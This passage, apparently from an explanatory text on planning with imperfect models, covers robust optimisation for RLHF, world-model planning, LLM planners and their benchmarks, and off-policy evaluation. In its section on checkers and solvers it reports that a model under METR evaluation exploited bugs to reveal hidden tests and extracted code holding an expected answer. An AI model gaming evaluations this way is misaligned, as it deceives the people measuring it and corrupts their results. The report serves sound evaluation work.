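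Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compare planning for the worst value with planning for the worst decision loss. Suppose two answers score 3 and 2, and these scores could be off by 2 points in total. A policy that protects its worst value gives each answer half the time, which ignores the ranking completely. A policy that limits its worst decision loss gives the higher-scoring answer 75% of the time. These were the highest gold scores each method reached in their experiments:

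| Method | Peak gold score |
|---|---|
| Worst decision loss | 1.43 |
| GRPO (standard reinforcement learning) | 1.27 |
| PPO (standard reinforcement learning) | 1.20 |
| Worst value | 0.79 |

Penalising distance from the original policy is the most familiar remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping and didn't raise the gold score at any given distance from the original policy, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. *ARMOR* (2026) reports a trade-off between stability and improvement, and finds that a very strong penalty discourages good and bad changes to the policy alike.

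Developers can also collect new comparisons on the optimised model's answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that splitting the total distance d into k equal rounds adds βd log k to the gain, as long as α and β stay the same. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that retraining slows over-optimisation but the gains shrink with each round.

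### How much caution to use

These cautious methods can give up real gains. Planning for the worst value did much worse than ordinary reinforcement learning in the experiments by Wang, Liu and Blanchet, and searching only ten options when the errors are ordinary noise gives up more than half of the available value. But some of the gains that caution seems to give up never existed. A manager who shrinks an estimate from 2 to 1 loses nothing if the project was worth only 1 on average.

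Decision-makers can tune the degree of caution. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) did this for a portfolio of 40 assets with 100 observations by varying the size of the uncertainty set. A small set led to better portfolios than no caution, but enlarging it further made them worse. Evaluating the portfolios on the data used to choose them underestimated their costs, while five-fold cross-validation, which holds back each fifth of the data in turn, overestimated them. The paper's own method calculates the optimistic bias with a formula and removes it, and it identified the best size. It requires solving only one optimisation problem for each size, but the user must know the mathematical form of the objective and the decision rule. Leave-one-out cross-validation performed similarly without that knowledge, but it required solving 100 problems for each size.

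The right amount also depends on how long a mistake lasts. If the town can move its stalls after any market day, a wrong assignment costs $150 and reveals three true profits, so the town can afford to try the plan with the highest estimate. If the stallholders sign leases for 300 market days, the same mistake costs $45,000, and the town has a much better reason to choose a plan with a slightly lower forecast that it can trust.

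## Planning a sequence of actions with a learned model

When the town puts a stall on a pitch, it also decides which pitches remain for the next stall. The action that earns the most today can be the wrong one, so the town has to plan ahead.

### One stall today, another tomorrow

Suppose North and East are free and stall C arrives today. A second stall will arrive tomorrow, and it is equally likely to be like A or like C. Each stall stays where the town puts it, and the town wants the highest combined daily profit.

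C earns $400 at North and $300 at East, but sending it to East gives the higher expected total. If C goes to North, tomorrow's stall has to take East, where it earns $200 or $300, an average of $250, so the expected total is $650. If the town sends C to East and leaves North for tomorrow's stall, that stall earns $600 or $400, an average of $500, so the expected total is $800.

Mathematicians call this kind of problem a Markov decision process. It has these parts:

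| Part | Meaning | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| State | Everything about the present that matters for the future | The free pitches and the stall that is waiting |
| Action | What the decision-maker can do | Put the stall at North or East |
| Transition | The probability of each next state, given the state and action | One pitch fewer is free, and a stall like A or C arrives |
| Reward | What the action earns at once | The stall's daily profit |
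| Horizon | How many steps ahead count | Two |

The value V(s) of a state is the highest expected total reward from that state onwards. The Bellman equation expresses it through the value of the next state, s′:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ × E[V(s′) | s, a] }

Here r is the reward, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. In *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal*, Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025) note that γ can serve as a crude model of how long the process will last. In the town, γ could be the chance that a second stall arrives. Holding North is then better if 300 + 500γ is more than 400 + 250γ, that is, if the chance is above 40%.

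When there are few states, the town can solve the equation backwards by first finding tomorrow's values ($500 for a free North and $250 for a free East) and then using them to compare today's actions. But a market with 20 pitches and three kinds of stall has about three million states, and a robot with a camera has far too many to list. The robot also sees only part of its surroundings, so it must estimate the state from its observations. The transition probabilities are usually unknown, so developers train a world model to predict what each action will lead to.

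### Three uses of a world model

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea of trying out actions on an internal model to Kenneth Craik in 1943. Many current models compress each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict how that list will change.

Model-predictive control (MPC) uses the model to replan every few steps. The planner predicts where many candidate action sequences would lead, scores each by how close it comes to the goal, carries out the first actions of the best one, observes the outcome and plans again (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026, *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*). The candidates often come from the cross-entropy method. For example, in Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, the standard planner for a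 model called DINO-WM draws 300 random plans, keeps the 30 with the best predicted outcomes and draws 300 new plans around those (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*). It runs 30 such rounds, so it evaluates 9,000 plans before the robot moves.

Tree search explores branching futures instead of a list of fixed plans. *Minibal* (2026) lists the four steps of Monte Carlo tree search. The program follows a promising branch to its end (selection), adds a new position (expansion), plays on at random to estimate how good that position is (simulation) and updates the averages along the branch (backpropagation). In 2018, AlphaZero replaced the random play with a neural network that outputs a value for the position and a probability P(a) for each move a. If the search has visited a position N times and tried move a N(a) times with an average result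 of Q(a), it next tries the move with the highest

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

where c controls how much it explores. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. A move with an average result of 0.5, a probability of 0.6 and 80 visits scores 0.57. One with an average of 0.3, a probability of 0.1 and a single visit scores 0.8, so the search tries that one next.

After its search, AlphaZero plays the most-visited move. Its network learns to predict the visit counts, so later searches start from better guesses. The network's value estimates also allow shorter searches. If a town already has learned estimates of the value of a free North and a free East tomorrow, it needs to look only one step ahead.

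*Finding the Time to Think* (2026) explains that AlphaZero needs a perfect simulator, such as the rules of chess, while MuZero (2020) searches with a learned model. The paper extends this line of work to settings where the environment keeps changing during the search, and trains an agent to choose how much to search. Like AlphaZero, its method needs a perfect simulator.

Dreamer, first published in 2020, uses the world model to train a policy that can then act without any search. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the procedure. Developers fit the model to real experience and let the policy act inside it for a number of steps. A second network, the critic, estimates the value of the states that the policy reaches. Training then shifts the policy towards actions with higher imagined returns, where the return R from step t is

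R(t) = r(t) + γ × [(1 − λ) × V(t+1) + λ × R(t+1)]

Training uses one imagined reward and then relies on the critic when λ is 0, while at λ = 1 it uses every imagined reward and needs the critic only for rewards beyond the last step. The improved policy can then collect more real experience for the model. The survey *World Models* (2026) notes that this moves the computation for planning into training, so decisions are fast afterwards.

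Dreamer has several successors. Dreamer 4 trains a Minecraft agent inside a video model learned largely from recorded video and actions, and World-VLA-Loop refines robot policies in a similar way, according to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026). *DiffDreamer* (2026) builds on the third version of Dreamer to fly quadrotor drones. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) uses normalizing flows to plan actions in several tasks and to train a policy for the Atari game Boxing.

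### Errors that compound

A model that predicts one step at a time has to use each prediction as the input for the next. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on how far such a forecast can drift. If each step adds an error of at most ε, and the real system multiplies an existing gap by at most L per step, the error after k steps is at most

ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

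For an error of 1 cm per step, this gives:

| L | Limit after 5 steps | Limit after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.4 cm | 4.9 cm |
| 1 | 5 cm | 20 cm |
| 1.2 | 7.4 cm | 187 cm |

*Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) notes that L is usually above 1 when a robot handles objects. A finger that lands slightly to one side of a block's centre can spin the block instead of pushing it.

When a model's errors compound, performance falls as the imagined horizon grows. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such a fall across nine tasks when policies trained on one-step models imagined five steps instead of one. A more direct check compares the error of a long forecast with the error when the model receives the true state at every step. If the ratio of the first error to the second rises with the horizon, errors are compounding. *SkyJEPA* (2026) makes this comparison for quadrotors.

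A model can also predict the state 20 steps ahead in a single jump. This avoids feeding prediction errors back into the model, but *Beyond Myopic World Models* warns that the distant state can be harder to learn, so a single jump isn't necessarily more accurate.

### Plans that leave the data behind

Training data mostly show sensible actions, but a planner also evaluates others, some of which lead to states unlike any in the data. You et al. call a plan a hole if the model predicts a low cost for it but the true cost is high. Decision loss is at most twice the largest error in predicted cost, so a single hole can greatly raise this bound.

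A plan chosen with a learned model can achieve much less than the model predicted. In *pico-WAM*, Pandya (2026) trained a small model for Push-T and found that it predicted an average of 10.9 pixels of progress for the chosen plans, which achieved only 1.2. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) found another problem on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door. Their planner scores a plan by the distance between its final image and a picture of the goal. This score separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.94 when it used the real final image, but only 0.54, barely better than guessing, when it used the model's predicted image.

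### Objective mismatch

Developers usually train a world model to predict the next state accurately, and then use it to earn reward. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named the gap between these two aims and compared prediction quality with reward for 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a running robot. Better predictions tended to go with higher reward on data from expert performance, but there was no clear trend on data covering the whole range of states.

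They also deliberately cut the reward obtained with one cart-pole model from 176 to 98 by adjusting only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, while slightly improving its predictions on the test data. The planned movements looked much the same except at one moment, when a small change was enough to spoil the outcome. A good prediction score therefore doesn't guarantee good control, though ordinary training wouldn't search for such a model.

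Newer experiments have found the mismatch between prediction loss and planning success in models that were not deliberately impaired. You et al. trained three Push-T models that differed only in their random starting point. Their prediction losses were within 8% of one another, but planning with them succeeded in 78%, 84% and 92% of attempts. Across all the study's runs, prediction loss had a rank correlation of 0.024 with success. A measure of accuracy on the states that the planner explores had a correlation of 0.62. However, choosing models by that measure did not beat choosing them by success, so the measure is more useful for explaining failures than for preventing them.

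Chance may explain some of the fourteen-point spread, because there were only three models and success rates are noisy. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) found that the success rate of unchanged models varied by up to 26 percentage points between evaluation seeds. In their own experiment, they saved Push-T models after each round of extra training. The first round cut one-step error by 32% and raised success from 90% to 94.4%. Over the fifteen models saved from then on, error kept falling, but its correlation with success was −0.010. In a navigation task, a 93% cut in error brought no detectable gain.

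One-step accuracy therefore seems to matter only up to a point. Cheung and He checked whether the models had run out of room to improve. On starting positions that were rare in the training data, success began at 80%, which left plenty of room. It rose to 89% after the first round and then stayed roughly flat.

### How far ahead a model can plan

Even perfect predictions don't help if the planning horizon is too short. Alrasheed and colleagues took moments from successful Meta-World demonstrations and compared the expert's next five steps with 100 random alternatives. They used a model to predict the outcome of each sequence, then scored it by how close it came to a later image from the demonstration. They then moved that target further into the future and recorded the greatest distance at which the expert's actions still outranked at least 90% of the alternatives.

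Across five ways of encoding the images, that distance was five to ten steps, but the tasks take 16 to 53 steps. Making the predictor 81 times larger didn't increase it. Another test replaced the model with the real simulator, which makes no errors. With a five-step forecast, success still fell from 92% to 41% when the target moved from five steps away to twenty. The learned model succeeded 40% of the time at twenty steps, so better predictions could hardly have helped.

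The problem is how the planner scores plans. A robot arm may have to move away from the goal to grip an object, and a planner that judges a five-step plan by closeness to the goal will reject that detour. The town would make the same mistake if it judged today's placement by today's profit. In terms of the Bellman equation, closeness to the goal is a poor substitute for V(s′).

A longer forecast or a nearer target avoids the problem, as these success rates show:

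| Planner | Plans from its own predictions | Observes and replans |
|---|---|---|
| Imagines 5 steps, distant goal | 23% | 30% |
| Imagines 30 steps, distant goal | 36% | 52% |
| Imagines 5 steps, subgoals 5 steps away | Not reported | 76% |

The 30-step planners used six times as much computation as the five-step ones. With equal computation, the planner that imagined 30 steps and replanned still reached 47%. Planning with subgoals worked best, but the subgoals came from an expert's solution to the same task, which a robot wouldn't have for a new task.

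### When more planning helps and when it hurts

A planner can fail because it never tried a good plan or because the model ranked a bad plan above a good one. Jia and colleagues distinguish these two failures by scoring a known solution with the planner's own model. The search was at fault if the solution scores better than every plan the planner tried, and otherwise the model's scoring was at fault.

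On Push-T, the search was at fault in 29 of 34 failures with one model and 23 of 28 with another. On Meta-World, the known solution never scored better than the planner's candidates, so those failures came from scoring. Searching four times as widely improved real outcomes only where the search had been at fault, and the improvement was clear for only one of the two models. The cause of failure also depends on the model. When Jia and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of the Push-T models, most failures came from scoring instead.

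Yin and colleagues show that a better search can prevent many planning failures. Their models take actions as input in blocks of five, but the standard planner draws the five independently at random, so they partly cancel out. If each action has a standard deviation of 1, the average of five has a standard deviation of only 0.45, while the averages in the training data vary about twice as much. Yin and colleagues instead drew one action per block and repeated it five times. With the same models and the same number of imagined plans, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes. At least 55% of the original failures were therefore due to the planner's search method, or at least 38% after allowing for chance. On one navigation task, the new search removed 11 of 13 failures, while switching to a newer model removed two.

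*IMWM* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Its planner barely improved when it used the true dynamics instead of the learned model but kept the same limited search.

If the model's scoring is at fault, a wider search gives it more chances to pick an overrated plan. Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, varied the effort spent on a single planning decision in Push-T and kept everything else the same:

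| Improvement steps for that decision | Successes out of 16 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 9 |
| 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 7 |

In one of the eight scenes, increasing the number of steps from 4 to 8 cut the predicted cost from 19.7 to 10.3 but turned a success into a failure. Every change in this experiment happened in that scene, so the result shows that extra planning can hurt, but not how often it does.

### Comparing the remedies

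Planning a few steps ahead and then replanning is the natural remedy for compounding errors, because each new observation corrects the accumulated error. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), planning only once cut success on a maze task from 89.6% to 61.8% when the search was small. But one thorough search can be a better use of the same amount of computation. On Push-T, it succeeded in 70 of 144 episodes, while replanning with the same total amount of search succeeded in 52. Replanning also adds little when the goal lies beyond the predicted steps. In the Meta-World tests, it raised success only from 23% to 30%.

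**Pessimism.** You and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to the predicted cost of plans that stray from the training data:

cautious cost = predicted cost + λ × distance from the data

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one plan has a predicted cost of 2 but ends 5 units from any recorded state, and another has a predicted cost of 4 and ends 1 unit away. With λ at 1, their cautious costs are 7 and 5, so the planner picks the second. As a different remedy, You and colleagues added a training term that ties the latent state to physical positions. It raised success rates by 1 to 8 percentage points on four tasks, though some of those gains are within the noise.

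There is better evidence for limiting the planner to plausible actions. Alrasheed and colleagues had a trained robot policy propose eight action sequences and used the world model only to choose among them, with nearby subgoals as targets. Success rose from 65% for the policy alone to 77%. On tasks with new objects or movements, success stayed near zero with or without the world model, because none of the proposed sequences was good. When the model scores sequences very poorly, it can fail to choose well even among good candidates. On 168 Meta-World tasks, Jia and colleagues solved 127 by averaging the 30 most relevant recorded action sequences without using the model. When the model chose among recorded sequences, it solved at most 87.

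**Data on untried actions.** New data can correct a model's errors about actions missing from its training data. Pandya returned to every fourth state of 206 recorded demonstrations in a simulator and tried altered versions of the next eight actions, which added 48,104 transitions. The block's best overlap with the target rose from 43.8% to 78.4% on average, and the correlation between predicted and true rankings of plans rose from 0.49 to 0.80. A policy that imitated the demonstrations without any planning reached nearly the same overlap, 78.3%, but completed the task in 23% of episodes, compared with 33% for the planner.

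To improve planning, the training data have to contain something new. Cheung and He trained more often on rare positions already in their records and found no detectable improvement. Trying new actions is easy in a simulator but can be slow or dangerous with real machines. New data are also needed whenever the policy changes, so World-VLA-Loop keeps adding the updated policy's attempts to its model's training data.

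**Value-equivalent models.** A model doesn't have to predict the next state correctly if it gets the value of that state right. Christopher Grimm and colleagues called this value equivalence in 2020. Anand and colleagues give a sufficient condition for a model to lead to the best decisions:

E[V(real next state)] − E[V(predicted next state)] = the same constant for every state and action

Suppose the town's model always predicts a stall that earns $500 at North and $250 at East. No such stall exists, so the prediction is wrong every day. But it gives a free North and a free East the right values, so the town correctly sends C to East. If the model overvalued both by $100, the town would still make the right choice.

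An accurate forecast of the average can fail this test. Anand and colleagues simulate a battery whose owner buys and sells power, with heavy penalties if the charge goes below empty or above full. Even a model that predicts the average charge exactly leads to a policy that differs significantly from the best one. The best policy often brings the battery close to empty, where small random swings in charge matter, and the average omits those swings.

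Nobody knows V in advance, since finding it is the purpose of planning. Anand and colleagues propose fitting the model for accuracy first and then adjusting it by reinforcement learning on the real system. MuZero, a related approach, trains its model to predict rewards, values and the moves that search ranks highest, but not to reproduce the next image.

Developers can also make a model decision-focused by training it on the reward that its plans earn. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) trained the model and the policy on one shared objective, a lower bound on expected reward. Their algorithm was competitive with earlier methods and did better on some tasks that require a lot of exploration.

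In *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs*, Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues (2026) extend the training described for single decisions to sequences of actions. As with the SPO loss, the reward changes in jumps, so training has no slope to follow. They rewrite the problem as a linear programme over how often the policy takes each action in each state, then average several randomly simplified versions to smooth out the jumps. On cart-pole, the average shortfall from the best achievable reward was about 3, compared with 45 for ordinary training and 10 for an earlier decision-focused method. On an inventory problem, where ordinary training already did well, the gain was modest.

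Lambert and colleagues tried a simpler version of the same idea, giving more weight in training to states near the best known path. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good path beforehand. As with single decisions, a model tailored to one reward is less useful for other rewards.

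## Using a language model to plan

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can plan from a description of the task in words, without the list of possible actions and the score for each outcome that a planner with a learned world model needs. The same model can plan a delivery, a staff rota or a research project.

### How text prediction yields plans

A language model takes a text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole plan is therefore

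P(plan | task) = P(token 1 | task) × P(token 2 | task, token 1) × …

Recipes, itineraries and solved puzzles are common in the training text, so a likely continuation of a task description is often a plan. But a likely plan may be bad or even impossible, because the formula contains no objective or constraints.

Developers have narrowed this gap by training models to write out their reasoning before the answer, so that they can try a step, find that it fails and go back. They also use reinforcement learning to reward answers that a program can check. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) says that training for reasoning problems probably explains why GPT-5 plans so much better than GPT-4.1. In *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), models rewarded for plans that met a checklist also improved on travel-planning tests outside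 their training data. Training was steadier on tasks with one definite best answer than on tasks with many acceptable ones.

### One delivery in three forms

Suppose a van is at a depot and a load of bread is at a bakery. The van must take the bread to the market, and two-way roads join all three places.

**The model writes the plan.** It outputs four steps: drive to the bakery, load the bread, drive to the market, and unload. This is the simplest arrangement, but nothing guarantees that the steps are possible.

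**The model translates and a solver plans.** The usual formal language is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which hold afterwards. Here are the driving action and the goal:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?x ?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (van ?x) (at ?x ?from) (road ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?x ?to) (not (at ?x ?from))))

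(:goal (at bread market))
```

A solver then searches for actions that lead from the starting state to the goal, and returns the same four steps. Its plans are always valid for the description it receives, so the remaining risk is that the model translates the problem incorrectly. If the model leaves out `(van ?x)`, the condition that only vans can drive, the shortest plan is a single step in which the bread drives to the market without a van.

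**The model acts, observes and revises.** An agent carries out one step at a time and reads the result before choosing the next:

| Action | Result |
|---|---|
| Drive to the bakery | Van at the bakery |
| Load the bread | Bread in the van |
| Drive to the market | Road closed |
| Drive to the depot | Van at the depot |
| Drive to the market | Van at the market |
| Unload | Bread at the market |

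The description didn't mention the closure, so the other two plans would have failed at the third step. But the agent discovers such errors by acting, which is dangerous when a step is irreversible.

Some methods combine a language model with other software. A checker can test a plan the model has written and send the errors back for another attempt. In *GenePlan* (2026), the model writes a program that solves every task of a given kind. With GPT-4o models, these programs scored 0.91 on a measure of plan quality where 1 is best, compared with 0.93 for the solver Fast Downward given 30 minutes per task.

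### From "can't plan" to rivalling the solvers

In 2022 Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues introduced PlanBench, a set of planning tests that includes stacking blocks and delivering packages. Its block tasks involve at most five blocks and 16 steps, yet the language models of the time did badly on them. Kambhampati and colleagues stated their conclusion in the title of a 2024 paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. LLM-Modulo is their name for pairing a language model with external checkers. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) cites a later test by Valmeekam's group on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 10–12% of the tasks alone and about 43% in an LLM-Modulo system.

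The first half of that title is now out of date. Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new tasks using eight kinds of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition, some with hundreds of blocks. The language models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. The researchers also replaced all the names with random strings, so that the models couldn't use words like "drive" and "truck" as hints. Each solver had 30 minutes per task.

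| Planner | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best solver) | 234 | 234 |

The results differed widely between kinds of task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 sandwich-making tasks, and the solver solved 23. On tasks with planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and the solver 31. Running both and keeping any valid plan would have solved at least 279 of the 360 tasks.

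These tests show that a language model can find long sequences of actions that follow exact rules. Any valid plan counted as a success, even if it was wasteful. In block tasks, Gemini often put every block on the table and then rebuilt the stacks. Corrêa and colleagues write that solvers keep a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible, and that language models use orders of magnitude more energy. The tasks also don't involve chance, vague goals or other people's reactions, which matter to an agent that trades on someone's behalf.

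La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, returned to PlanBench with newer models. They compared each model alone with a system in which the model translates the task, a solver plans, and error messages help the model to repair its translation. These are the success rates:

| Task set | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with solver | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with solver |
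|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Blocks, names disguised | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Logistics, names disguised | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |

The solver greatly improved GPT-5.4's scores but made no difference to Gemini's, which were already nearly perfect. GPT-5.4's low scores without the solver are surprising because the older GPT-5 did well on Corrêa and colleagues' larger tasks, so prompts and settings probably matter too. La Malfa and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to judge the plans. When it judged the same plans three times, some of GPT-5.4's scores varied by up to 12 percentage points, but the three perfect scores didn't change.

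### Familiar words, long corridors and tangled constraints

A model may solve a delivery task because it has read about many deliveries. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) isolated the effect of wording by renaming a growing share of the actions and conditions in 40 block tasks. The possible moves and the shortest plans stayed the same, so wording alone accounted for the fall in valid plans from 67.5% to 40%. The experiment used only Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss under full renaming was far smaller, at 14 of 245 tasks. Gemini sometimes recognised the disguised puzzle from its structure, but that can't fully explain its smaller loss, because it lost only seven tasks across the four kinds it never recognised.

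Other tests keep the wording simple and make the plan long. Monti and colleagues reduced Sokoban to a straight corridor in which the player pushes one box to the far end. GPT-5, GPT-oss 120B and DeepSeek-R1 got steadily worse once the solution needed more than about 25 moves. There are no routes to choose between, so the difficulty is in counting. If each step carries a probability p of a slip, the chance of getting through ℓ steps is about

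(1 − p)^ℓ

If each step independently has a 1% chance of error, the chance of completing a plan without error is 78% for 25 steps and 37% for 100. Access to a solver helped only modestly, perhaps because the model still had to describe the corridor correctly.

La Malfa and colleagues tested models on corridors of 90 to 100 squares, with and without their solver system. Adding the system raised GPT-5's score from 34% to 40%, but lowered Gemini 3 Flash's from 76% to 68% and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78% to 20%. A solver can therefore make a good planner worse if the translation introduces errors.

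Practical planning combines many constraints, and a choice that satisfies one can break another. PlanningBench covers more than 30 kinds of such tasks, including staff rotas, factory schedules and emergency response. A plan must meet every item on a checklist, and even the strongest models that Zhao and colleagues tested had limited success. The scores are low partly because the software that generates the tasks makes a problem harder whenever a model solves it. They show that hard cases still exist, but they do not measure how often a current model would fail to plan an ordinary rota.

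A model can also score low because it interprets the task differently from the answer key. GPT-5.4 scored only 5.3% on a set of trip-planning tasks whose key counts a travel day as a day spent in both cities. La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only for the city of departure, which is a reasonable reading.

### Work that takes days

Agents also face tasks for which nobody has written down the possible actions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. In METR's original tests, the time horizon of leading models doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An update in November 2026 added much longer tasks and more open-ended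 ones, and some abilities were still growing exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The trend is more certain than any single figure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) estimates about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. There were few long tasks to measure with. Of the 228 tasks in METR's suite at the start of 2026, only 31 take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

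A long horizon shows that an agent can keep a series of decisions on course and recover from mistakes, but most of these tasks are in software and have goals that are easy to score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise finds the recent speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to verify. METR also had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. On that task, though, the best models had improved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

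Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, test a narrower skill, choosing which experiment to run next. In eight AI research tasks, a model proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, the same in every run, writes the code. Each attempt has 40 hours on one graphics processor. The main score compares the model with the best attempt by human experts:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time to reach a score / model's time to reach the same score

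The multiplier is the time an expert needs to reach a result divided by the time the model needs to reach it, so it is 2 if the expert needs 40 hours and the model 20. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of the final result has doubled only every 14.6 months. Models' speed at reaching expert results is therefore improving much faster than their ability to surpass those results.

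The transcripts also show the optimiser's curse. In the strongest human runs, people first measured how much a score varied by chance, and later ignored gains smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it had little protection against choosing a lucky result.

Jaffe and Sherburn then withheld the scoring rule in four tasks, which is closer to real research. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with so few tasks the drop could be chance, and the experts the model was compared with had seen the rule. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a newly invented component. The experts' submissions didn't either, so this result is better evidence about the tasks than about a human advantage.

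TasteVal does not test the choice of which problem to study. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to testing this by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimated agreement among people is 77%. The benchmark treats expert opinion as the correct answer, however, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have led to better research.

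### When to keep a solver or a checker

A checker is worth keeping wherever a program can test a plan. Suppose 3% of delivery plans fail, roughly Gemini 3 Flash's failure rate on PlanBench, and each failure costs $200. Without a checker, failures cost an average of $6 per plan, while replaying the steps in software costs almost nothing. The checker should be an exact program if possible, because a language model acting as judge also makes errors.

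A checker can't establish that a plan is the best one. If the market town asked a language model to place its stalls and got A at North, B at South and C at East, the plan would pass every check but earn $150 a day less than the best assignment. A solver is better when the objective and constraints are easy to write down and the gap between a valid plan and the best one matters. It is also cheaper when an organisation needs thousands of plans. The language model can still translate the request for the solver, provided someone tests the translation on cases with known answers.

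Some organisations may want to send easy tasks to a language model and hard ones to a solver. In Debnath and colleagues' experiment, the solver solved every task, so using the language model could save time or money but couldn't raise the success rate. Routing by the structure of the problem alone solved at most 73% of tasks in each of three domains. Their best rule solved at least 99% after they tuned it on 140 of the language model's successes and failures.

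A program can enforce the budget and deadline for a goal that nobody can score, such as choosing a promising research question, but a person has to judge the rest. An agent also needs limits that apply before it acts, especially on payments and other steps that are hard to reverse. The agent should not have access to those limits or the scoring code. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs to reveal hidden tests and extracted source code containing an expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those runs.

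## Testing a decision rule before relying on it

Anyone who adopts a decision rule, whether it comes from an optimiser, a planner or a language model, needs to know how much better it will do than current practice. Past records provide only part of the answer.

### Why a test set scores a predictor but not a rule

We can use held-out cases to score a predictor, but not a decision rule when it picks a different action from the one on record. Suppose an agency sent a refugee family to Eastville, where nobody in the family found work. That outcome counts against a forecast of a 70% chance of work in Eastville. But if a new rule would have sent the family to Westville, the records don't show whether anyone would have found work there.

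Estimating how a rule would have done from records of other decisions is called off-policy evaluation. The three methods that use records, and the trial that avoids the problem, differ in what they assume:

| Method | Source of the missing outcomes | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based estimate | A predictor | The predictor is right on average about the actions the rule picks |
| Inverse probability weighting | Cases where the rule agrees with the record | Every action the rule picks had a known chance above zero, and nothing unrecorded influenced both action and outcome |
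| Doubly robust estimate | A predictor, corrected with the cases of agreement | As for weighting, except that the probabilities may be wrong if the predictor is right |
| Randomised trial | Real use of the rule | Chance decides which cases get the rule |

All four also assume that one person's action doesn't affect another person's outcome, although a trial's design can reduce that problem.

### Eight families and two towns

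Suppose a coin flip placed each of eight families in one of two towns. A new rule agrees with the coin for four of them, and two of those four found work. Weighting divides each outcome by the probability p of the recorded action:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ Y/p, summed over the cases of agreement

Here Y is 1 if the family found work and 0 if not, N is 8 and p is 0.5. Each of the four families therefore counts twice, once for itself and once for a family that the coin sent to the other town. The estimate is (1/0.5 + 1/0.5) / 8 = 0.50.

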